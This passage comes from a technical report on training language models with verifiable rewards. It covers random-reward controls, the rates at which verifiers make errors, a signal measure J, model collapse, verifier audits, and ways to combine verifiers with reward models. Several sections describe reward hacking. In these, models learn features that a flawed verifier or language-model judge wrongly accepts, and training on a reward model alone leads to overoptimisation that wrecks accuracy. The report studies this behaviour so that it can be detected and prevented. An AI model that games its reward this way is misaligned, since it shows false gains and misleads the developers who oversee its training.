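*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt also matters. Researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Apparently, even a meaningless question can bring out useful behaviour if the prompt presents it as a mathematics problem, and some random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

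The strongest rebuttal concerns wrong answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of the "incorrect" labels used by Shao and colleagues and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the checker had failed to recognize equivalent ways of writing the same answer. Zhu and Kang then cleaned the set using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it.

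Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining labels, which really were wrong, than when trained on correct labels. The gap in the original study was 5.0 points. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for using the right format. It beat the starting model with one attempt per problem but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when both had several attempts, so its range of solutions had narrowed.

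Using random integers as answer keys made the model worse than it was before training. A random answer key rewards only the few responses that happen to match a meaningless number, whereas a coin flip rewards half of all responses regardless of what they contain. Zhu and Kang's results weaken the claim that wrong labels work nearly as well as correct ones, but because the two experiments differ, they don't refute the 21.4-point gain from coin flips.

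### Controls for a fair test

How much the verdicts appear to add depends heavily on what they are compared with. The table uses Shao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 78.5% on MATH-500 with correct labels.

| Comparison | MATH-500 score | Lead from correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.4 | 29.1 |
| Format reward | 63.2 | 15.3 |
| Starting model, told to use Python | 64.4 | 14.1 |
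| Random rewards | 70.8 | 7.7 |

A study that reported only the first row would make checking look nearly four times as valuable as one that reported only the last.

The most informative control is to shuffle the verdicts within each prompt. In the car example, two of the eight responses would still get a reward, but a random draw would decide which two. The prompts, responses and success rate stay the same, and only the link between reward and correctness disappears. For supervised fine-tuning, a developer can train on the same number of randomly chosen responses. For DPO, they can randomly decide which response in each pair is "chosen". The DPO control is worth running because even reversed pairs improved the model in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

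The starting model also needs a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least improve the model more than adding worked examples to the prompt or asking it to reason step by step. A format-only reward instead tests whether the model has merely learned to put its answers where the checker can find them.

Researchers who train only one model family, such as Qwen2.5-Math, could attribute a gain to the labels when training only strengthened a behavior the model already had. Including at least one model from another family, such as Llama or OLMo, makes this mistake less likely.

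The test problems should be newer than the model's training data. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the training cutoff of every model in the study, correct labels had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so a study needs more than one new test. Even with 500 problems, as in MATH-500, the margin of error on the difference between two scores in the 70s is about 5 points, before allowing for variation between training runs.

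To compare verifier labels with reward-model labels, the study should also score the same responses with an ordinary reward model and train with both objectives, as in the two-by-two design described earlier.

By these standards, the RLVR results for Tülu 3 and Cooper are incomplete, because neither included a random-reward run. But Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, and Cooper's Math-Verify reward improved Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 3.7 points. Since random rewards rarely help Llama models, the verifiers probably account for most of those gains.

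## When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers make mistakes, even though researchers often call their labels "ground truth". Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but mistakes that a model can learn to cause are more dangerous, even if they are rare at the start.

### Typical errors

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

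Whether a checker accepts a correct answer depends heavily on its settings. One audit in the survey tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

Unit tests cover only some inputs, so they more often accept wrong programs. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has only three tests per problem. Its original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Extra tests written by a language model can instead reject correct programs. In one study of coding tasks, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

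Model-based verifiers also tend to accept too many wrong answers, with exceptions such as AceMath-7B-RM. Combining several of them has limited benefit because they make similar mistakes. By one estimate, nine leading language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Even a perfect comparison gives a bad label if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of about 20% in PRM800K, a dataset of labelled mathematical reasoning, and 62% in a sample of problems about writing database queries.

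### The signal factor J

A single number summarises how much a verifier's errors weaken the training signal. A correct response gets a reward of 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − ρ⁻, where ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate. A wrong response gets a reward only if the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its average reward is the false-positive rate, ρ⁺. The difference is

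$$J = (1 - \rho^{-}) - \rho^{+} = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Because GRPO compares each response with its group, any reward that correct and wrong responses receive equally cancels out. Only the difference between their average rewards, J, trains the model to prefer correct responses. J is 1 with a perfect verifier and 0 with one that ignores correctness. If J is negative, the verifier favours wrong responses.

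In the example with 1,000 answers, the reward model has J = 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70, and the checker has J = 1 − 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.89. With the real error rates given at the start of the report, J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker on MATH-500, 0.50 for the language model used as a checker, and 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM. The last two have a similar J even though one errs mostly by accepting wrong answers and the other by rejecting correct ones.

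Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J predicts for GRPO when errors are random. Random here means that every wrong response has the same chance of being a false positive, and every correct response has the same chance of being a false negative. If *p* is the model's share of wrong responses to a prompt, then in the simplest version of their analysis

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

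where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong responses eventually disappear, however noisy the verifier is. A smaller J only makes this take longer. As a rough guide, the number of steps grows as 1/J, so training would take about 1.4 times as many steps with the reward model as with a perfect verifier, and 1.1 times as many with the checker.

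This seems to contradict the precision limit, which capped a model trained on the reward model's labels at 66% accuracy. But reinforcement learning keeps labelling new responses. If errors are random, a wrong answer that is rewarded once will probably not be rewarded the next time, whereas a fixed dataset keeps the mistake.

The 1/J rule is too optimistic on hard problems because it leaves out σ. The table shows J/σ as a percentage of its value for a perfect verifier, assuming large groups of responses.

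| Correct answers among the 1,000 | Reward model | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 65% | 91% |
| 10 | 17% | 65% |

When nearly every answer is wrong, most of the reward model's "high" labels are false positives. They add variation unrelated to correctness to the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation then shrinks the useful part of the signal.

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test results. The model started at 12.8% accuracy. Each figure is an average of five runs.

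| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The second row has the same error rates as the example reward model, and training still achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from clean labels. Accuracy collapsed once J was negative, as predicted. The runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so they can't show whether longer training on noisy labels would eventually have matched the clean-label result.

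The two runs with J = 0.3 also differ in the direction the formula predicts. False positives do more harm than false negatives when most responses are wrong, as they were here, and less when most are right.

### Can more computing power make up for noise?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with verifier false-positive and false-negative rates from 0% to 50%. They varied the amount of computation by sampling 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt.

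Sampling more responses helped but did not fully offset the verifier's errors. According to the formula fitted to the larger model's results, going from 8 responses to 32 adds about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while raising both error rates from 0% to 40% removes about 18. In a separate set of runs, however, 64 responses with both error rates at 30% beat 4 responses with a perfect verifier, so a developer can sometimes make up for noise, but in this case it took 16 times as many responses.

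This doesn't quite refute the prediction that random noise only slows learning, because each run made one pass through the data and used a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that final accuracy depends on J under such a penalty, since training settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but their fitted formulas give this little support. For the larger model, the formula implies that accuracy would rise by 8.5 points with 30% false positives alone and by 7.8 points with 30% false negatives alone. For the smaller model, it implies losses of 6.1 and 2.1 points respectively, so false positives do more harm. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because each setting had only one run and the larger model's formula predicts such large benefits from noise.

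Some models tolerate random noise much better than others. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending partly on the model. Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, so their tolerance may reflect Qwen's particular traits more than the general effect of noise.

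### Errors shared by a group of responses

Two verifiers with the same error rates can also have different effects because their errors are grouped differently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on MBPP with 16 responses per prompt. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, with a small penalty for responses with no code block. They flipped test results in four ways, each with a 10% probability. The table gives the best reward on 90 held-out problems, measured with the real tests.

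| What the noise flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results across the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every result for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Noise that varied between responses did more damage than noise that the whole group shared. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

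The mathematics of GRPO explains why whole-group noise does so little harm. Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens with probability *p*, and *A* is the set of advantages without noise, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A$$

With 10% noise, the average signal is therefore 80% as strong and still points in the right direction. (The formula leaves out the penalty for missing code.)

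Suppose the model gets a problem wrong eight times out of eight, and each reward is 0 or 1. A whole-group flip changes all eight rewards to 1, so they are still equal and the model learns nothing. If each reward instead has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong response gets a reward of 1. If only one does, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a lone correct answer.

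Plesner and colleagues tested higher levels of whole-group noise on Qwen3. They averaged two late evaluations of each run, which gave 0.890 without noise. The average was within 1 percentage point of this at every tested noise rate up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the best reward was 8 points lower than without noise.

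These results may not apply to wrong answer keys. The noise was drawn afresh each time a prompt was used, but a wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent errors of this kind.

They also tried two model-based verifiers, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the best reward on the held-out problems was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the reward peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the verifier's scores kept rising, which suggests overoptimisation. Both verifiers recognised over 90% of passing results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. They did only one run with each verifier, so it isn't clear which of the verifiers' differences mattered.

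Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues' paper as advising developers to put precision first, but its current version doesn't support that advice. Plesner and colleagues varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, but they used a kind of group noise for which swapping the two rates leaves the training signal essentially unchanged.

### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Random false positives give the model nothing to learn, because no kind of wrong answer is rewarded more than any other. But if the verifier always accepts wrong answers that share some feature, the model can earn rewards by producing that feature.

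In the example, the checker accepts 7 of the 700 wrong answers. Suppose these 7 share a feature that the checker always accepts, while it still randomly rejects 10% of correct answers. The error rates and J are the same as before, but answers with the feature now earn an average reward of 1 and correct answers earn 0.9.

If the model repeatedly imitates whatever the checker accepts and then samples again, the ratio of exploiting answers to correct ones grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round. The ratio starts at 7 to 300, so accuracy first jumps from 30% to over 97%. It falls to 94% by round 10, and by round 36 more than half of the answers are exploits. A real model could reach that point sooner, because a feature that works on one problem may also work on problems the model can't solve. The exploit could also disappear by chance while it is still rare.

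Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on arithmetic problems, where they could check every answer exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a correct verifier, then added one kind of error at a time. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. False positives tied to a feature of the response led to one of two worse outcomes:

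- In a plateau, accuracy improves but levels off too low. Once nearly every response has the accepted feature, nearly every response gets the same reward and there is little left to learn from.
- In a collapse, accuracy falls, because producing the feature goes along with a bad way of solving the problem.

Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy with the correct verifier, 64.3% when the verifier also accepted anything with a harmless feature, and 0.6% when the accepted feature accompanied a bad method.

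Egashira and colleagues predict which outcome a feature will cause by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given the sampled responses with that feature. This average, the feature's conditional advantage, is positive if responses with the feature are correct more often than the others. In the experiments, common features tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare features with a negative value usually died out.

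The number of errors the verifier made at the start did not reliably predict the results of training. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, and accuracy reached a plateau. The researchers then halved the accepted range to cover only one side. This removed some false positives, which raised the initial J, but the results got worse, probably because training now pushed all the answers in one direction.

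False negatives did much less damage, even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can learn despite false negatives as long as some correct answers pass, but it can't learn a topic if the verifier rejects every answer on it.

Verifiers that nobody has deliberately damaged also make exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed after the model found responses that a language-model judge wrongly accepted. VerifyRM failed in a similar way in the Cooper experiments.

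Not every consistent error leads to exploitation. In another study, weak MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the weak tests.

### Repeated training on filtered data

A similar problem can arise without reinforcement learning, when developers train a model on its own responses, sample new ones, and train again. Without outside information, quality can decline with each round, which researchers call model collapse. Filtering the responses with even an imperfect verifier can prevent this.

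Feng and colleagues also tested their formula for when a filter suffices on a model that calculates eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. The model's answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was good enough for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was good enough for only 19.2%. The model often produced a good answer but failed to select it.

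A new model trained on up to 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original. The researchers then simulated verifiers that kept every good answer and a fixed share of the bad ones. With large datasets, the new model beat the original once the verifier let through less than about 54% of bad answers (*p*⋆ above about 0.65). A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy.

A model that is better at a task isn't always better at verifying outputs for it. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and either Llama-2 or Llama-3 selected which ones to train on. Llama-3 was better at writing summaries, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones, while training on Llama-2's selections produced a better model than the original. Both models selected the summaries they considered most probable, so the result might not hold for a verifier that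 compares each summary with a reference.

Several rounds of filtering can produce a different result from one. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies this with linear regression, where the model is a set of numbers θ that it has to estimate. The verifier rejects data that is too far from what its own estimate, θ_c, would predict. After *k* rounds, the model's estimate θ̂_*k* satisfies

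$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{sampling noise}$$

where *D_k* is the average squared distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's after *k* rounds, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks every round, and the noise disappears if the amount of verified data keeps growing. The model therefore converges to what the verifier believes, whether or not that is true.

Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 7, and each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate.

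| Verifier's estimate | Model's estimate after each round | Error, from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5, 9.25, 9.63, … | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38, … → 0 |
| 11 | 9, 10, 10.5, … | 3, 1, 0, 0.5, … → 1 |
| 15 | 11, 13, 14, … | 3, 1, 3, 4, … → 5 |

With the slightly biased verifier, the model reaches the right answer and then moves away from it, but still ends up better than it started. With the strongly biased one, the first round helps, but more rounds leave the model worse than before. Making the verifier stricter changes only how quickly the model converges, so it can't correct a bias.

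Experiments with larger models look similar, although language models are far more complicated than linear regression and often have no single correct answer to converge to. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a strong verifier, image quality improved quickly and then levelled off, almost reaching that of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or a decline. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds and then stopped improving. Its verifier compared the summaries with human-written references, so verifier bias isn't the obvious reason for the plateau.

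### How to audit a verifier

The method for auditing a reward model mostly works for a verifier too, but false positives may be so rare that a random sample contains hardly any. Reviewing accepted and rejected responses separately works better.

Before training:

1. Record the verifier's version and settings, and use the same ones throughout.
2. Sample about 1,000 responses from the model that will go through training, and run the verifier on them.
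3. Have people review 150 accepted and 150 rejected responses without seeing the verdicts. Estimate the error rates and J.
4. Read all the mistakes and look for features they share. A pattern among the false positives is more worrying than a higher rate of unrelated ones.
5. Write difficult test cases. These should include correct answers in unusual forms, and responses that look plausible but don't solve the problem.
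6. Check a sample of the reference answers, starting with problems on which the model keeps giving the same answer but the key has another.

For step 3, suppose the verifier is the example checker, which accepted 277 of the 1,000 answers and rejected 723. The reviewers find 4 wrong answers among the 150 accepted ones they review and 6 correct answers among the 150 rejected ones.

| | Calculation | Estimate |
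|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 4/150 × 277 | about 7 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6/150 × 723 | about 29 |
| Correct answers in total | 277 − 7 + 29 | about 299 |
| False-positive rate | 7/701 | 1% |
| False-negative rate | 29/299 | 10% |
| J | 1 − 0.01 − 0.10 | 0.89 |

Four mistakes are too few to estimate precisely what share of accepted answers is wrong. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 7%.

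These figures can change during training. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong responses from weak models but 83% of those from strong ones. Developers should therefore keep checking once training has started:

1. Every few hundred steps, compare the training reward with held-out accuracy, as with a reward model, using the most reliable check available.
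2. Review new samples of accepted and rejected responses, and estimate J again.
3. Track how often accepted responses contain any feature that the first audit linked to false positives. Look for new habits as well, such as many responses starting to look alike.
4. Track the share of prompts on which every response passes. If this approaches 100% while held-out accuracy stays low, the model has probably found an error it can exploit.

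The right response depends on the kind of error:

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| The verifier rejects correct answers in certain forms | Fix the rules, or have a second checker review rejected answers |
| Errors look random and J is well above 0 | Continue, but expect slower learning and perhaps lower final accuracy |
| Reference answers are wrong | Correct or remove those problems |
| A feature linked to false positives is becoming more common | Stop, fix the verifier, and return to a checkpoint from before the feature spread |

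A second checker can add little training time. In one study in the survey, having a small model review rejected answers raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. The study didn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepted, so a developer should audit that model too.

A trusted verifier that is too expensive to use on every training step may still help if used on some. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on one step in ten, runs that would have reached a plateau mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier on every other step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded, alongside correct reasoning.

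## Labelling attributes that no program can check

Verifiers can't label most of what people want from an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, advises developers to make a task checkable if they can, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't checkable. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot a program can't easily check.

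Many attributes are partly checkable:

| Attribute | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether it matches the key | Whether the reasoning is valid |
| Format | Word limits, number of paragraphs, forbidden words | Whether the layout makes the response easier to read |
| Code | Results on the tests | Untested inputs, readability |
| Factual accuracy | Whether the response contains a known fact | Whether everything else in it is true |
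| Verbosity | Number of words | Whether the length suits the question |
| Complexity | Reading level | Whether the level suits the reader |
| Helpfulness, tone, depth | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

### A steering example with two sources of labels

SteerLM puts a separate score for each attribute in the prompt, so a developer can get the correctness score from a checker and the other scores from a reward model. Suppose four responses answer the earlier question, which asks how far a car travels in 4 hours if it covers 150 km in 2.5 hours. The correct answer is 240 km. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 4.

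| Response | Correctness, reward model | Correctness, checker | Helpfulness, reward model | Verbosity, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "240 km" and nothing else | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the speed, multiplies by 4, gets 240 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Same working in four paragraphs, plus a false remark about speedometers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Confidently multiplies 150 by 4, gets 600 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

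The checker fixes the last response's correctness score, so the model no longer learns that 600 is a nearly correct answer. In the running example with 1,000 answers, the same change raises accuracy on requests for correct answers from 66% to 97%.

The checker reads only the final answer, so it still misses the false remark in the third response. The reward model may also have given that response the highest helpfulness score because it is long. The wrong answer still has a helpfulness score of 3, so someone who requests high helpfulness without requesting correctness will get some confident mistakes.

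Requesting both can improve accuracy further. Suppose the reward model gives high helpfulness scores to 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of the 277 answers that the checker accepts, about 243 correct and 1.4 wrong ones would also get high scores, for an accuracy of 99.4%. This assumes that the two labellers make independent mistakes. If both labellers miss the same errors, all 7 wrong answers stay and accuracy is 97.2%.

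The checker cannot assess helpfulness, so errors in the reward model's helpfulness score still limit how much helpfulness improves. These errors can also make responses longer unless the user requests a verbosity level as well.

### Combining signals into one reward

Score conditioning can keep attributes separate, but reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward. The obvious choice is a weighted sum. Suppose correctness is scored 0 or 1, a correct but curt answer scores 0.2 out of 1 for helpfulness, and a wrong but polished one scores 0.9. With equal weights on correctness and helpfulness, the correct answer gets a reward of 0.60 and the wrong one gets 0.45. With a weight of 0.3 on correctness and 0.7 on helpfulness, the correct answer gets 0.44 and the wrong one gets 0.63.

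A developer can instead use the reward model to set a minimum standard. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that starts with a verifier's result on explicit instructions and penalises responses that pass but score below a threshold on a reward model. The threshold differs for each prompt, and in the best version it was the average score of eight responses to the same prompt from a much larger model. Comparing against this average should cancel any error that the reward model makes equally on every response to that prompt.

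Another option is to avoid trading one requirement against another. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, rank one response above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. If response A passes checks 1 and 2, B passes only check 3, and C passes only check 1, then A ranks above C, but B has no rank relative to either.

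They tested this on a small program-writing task with 60 checks, using three targets and five runs for each. In all 15 runs, their method reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO, with the share of passed checks as its reward, reached that level in only seven of the 15 runs, even with 512,000 programs. On one target, GRPO's programs passed 98% of the checks on average but almost never passed one particular check.

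The drawback is that fewer pairs of responses are comparable as the number of checks grows. If each response has an independent 50% chance of passing each check, one of two responses beats the other 59% of the time with three checks and 11% of the time with ten.

### HERO

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, let the verifier separate accepted from rejected responses and use a reward model only to rank responses within each group. Their method, HERO, gives each response the reward

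$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejects it} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here *s* is the response's reward-model score, and *s*_min and *s*_max are the lowest and highest scores among responses to the same prompt with the same verdict. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, while α and β set the width of each group's range. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

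Suppose α and β are both 0.05. The reward model gives three rejected responses scores of 7, 4 and 1, and two accepted ones scores of 5 and 2. The rejected responses get rewards of 0.05, 0 and −0.05, and the accepted ones get 1.05 and 0.95. The rejected response with a score of 7 therefore gets a lower reward than either accepted one, though a weighted sum could have ranked it higher.

Unlike GRPO with a verifier alone, HERO also learns from prompts on which every response fails. The reward model gives these responses slightly different rewards, and versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation scale those differences up to the same size as on other prompts. The reward model's scores alone then determine what the model learns from the hardest prompts.

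Tao and colleagues first tested both labellers on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no wrong ones. At a low threshold, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 91.7% of correct answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. At the highest threshold they tried, it accepted fewer correct answers than the checker and still accepted 18.1% of wrong ones.

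They then briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and trained it on either 2,000 problems that the checker handled well or 2,000 that it handled badly. Each cell gives two average scores, first on test problems with easy-to-check answers, then on those with hard-to-check answers.

| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 / 47.1 | 48.2 / 47.1 |
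| Reward model only | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 |

HERO did best in every case, and it also had the highest averages with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. With Qwen, its lead over the reward model was small when the training problems were hard to check. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the verifier rarely accepting anything. The lead didn't shrink this way with OctoThinker, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

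How the two rewards were combined mattered. Training on a weighted sum of them gave scores between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy-to-check tests, at best barely higher than training on the verifier's reward alone. In *Tülu 3*, adding reward-model scores to the verifier's reward didn't help either.

The quality of the reward model mattered less. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised the average on easy-to-check tests by 0.8 points and lowered the score on one hard-to-check test by 1.8 points. Perhaps the smaller model already ranks responses well enough, or perhaps any difference in scores helps when the verifier gives every response the same verdict. Shuffling the reward-model scores within each group would distinguish these explanations. It would also be a useful control because Qwen models can improve even with random rewards.

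The verifier also seems to protect against overoptimisation. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to nearly zero. The reward model's results in the table presumably come from before such a collapse. Training with the same reward model on easy-to-check problems caused no collapse.

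### Routing by prompt type

HERO can't form its groups for the many prompts that have no answer key. A developer can instead send each prompt to whichever labeller suits it.

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an early example from Nvidia. The team checked responses to GSM8K and MATH prompts against the answer key, and used a Python program to check responses to prompts with constraints such as "three paragraphs". They labelled correct responses "chosen" and incorrect ones "rejected".

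Where no program could check the responses, a language-model judge compared each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the team kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. The team later replaced the judge with a reward model trained on 10,000 human-labelled HelpSteer2 examples. On RewardBench's "Chat-Hard" category, where the two responses are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the judge 54%. The report doesn't compare this approach with using one labeller for everything, so it doesn't show how much using different labellers helped.

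Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts, which were all mathematics, all chat, or half of each. The rewards came from a rule-based verifier, a reward model that never saw the answer key, or both.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
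| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half each, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half each, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Routing raised the mathematics scores slightly compared with using the reward model for everything, but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points. The gain on MATH-500 is only 12 problems out of 500, which could be chance. The AlpacaEval score probably dropped because the verifier doesn't reward clear explanations, so half the prompts no longer trained the model to write well.

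Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may itself recognise good reasoning. But the main experiments used Qwen models, so some of the gain may come from training in general rather than from either set of labels.

Developers can also use the two rewards one after the other. Training on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2 on MATH-500, 80.3 on Arena-Hard and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. This took twice as much training as the runs in the table, so the higher scores may come from the extra training rather than the order.

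### Joint training and guided decoding

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, train one model on several objectives without merging their labels. The model has a separate output layer, or head, for each objective, and the heads share the rest of the network. Each head learns from its own preference pairs through DPO. At run time, a user can pick one head or take a weighted average of the heads' outputs.

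The researchers also tried guided decoding, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model generates several candidates for the next step, a process reward model (a reward model for partial responses) scores them, and the model continues from the highest-scoring one. For mathematics, the labels for this reward model came partly from completing each partial solution several times and checking the final answers. A verifier's checks during the reward model's training can therefore help at run time, even when no answer key is available.

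The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH. A language-model judge, calibrated on human ratings, scored how engaging the explanations were.

| Method | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary decoding | 71.1% | 0.50 |
| Joint training, average of both heads | 72.5% | 0.87 |
| Before training, step-by-step decoding | 68.5% | 0.51 |
| Decoding guided by accuracy | 79.9% | 0.46 |
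| Decoding guided by engagement | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| Joint training, then decoding guided by accuracy | 80.0% | 0.86 |

Joint training made the explanations much more engaging but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. Guided decoding raised accuracy by 11.4 points and made the explanations slightly less engaging. Using both kept nearly all of each gain. However, guided decoding needs extra computation for every question. In a speed test with five candidates per step, it took about four times as long as random selection.

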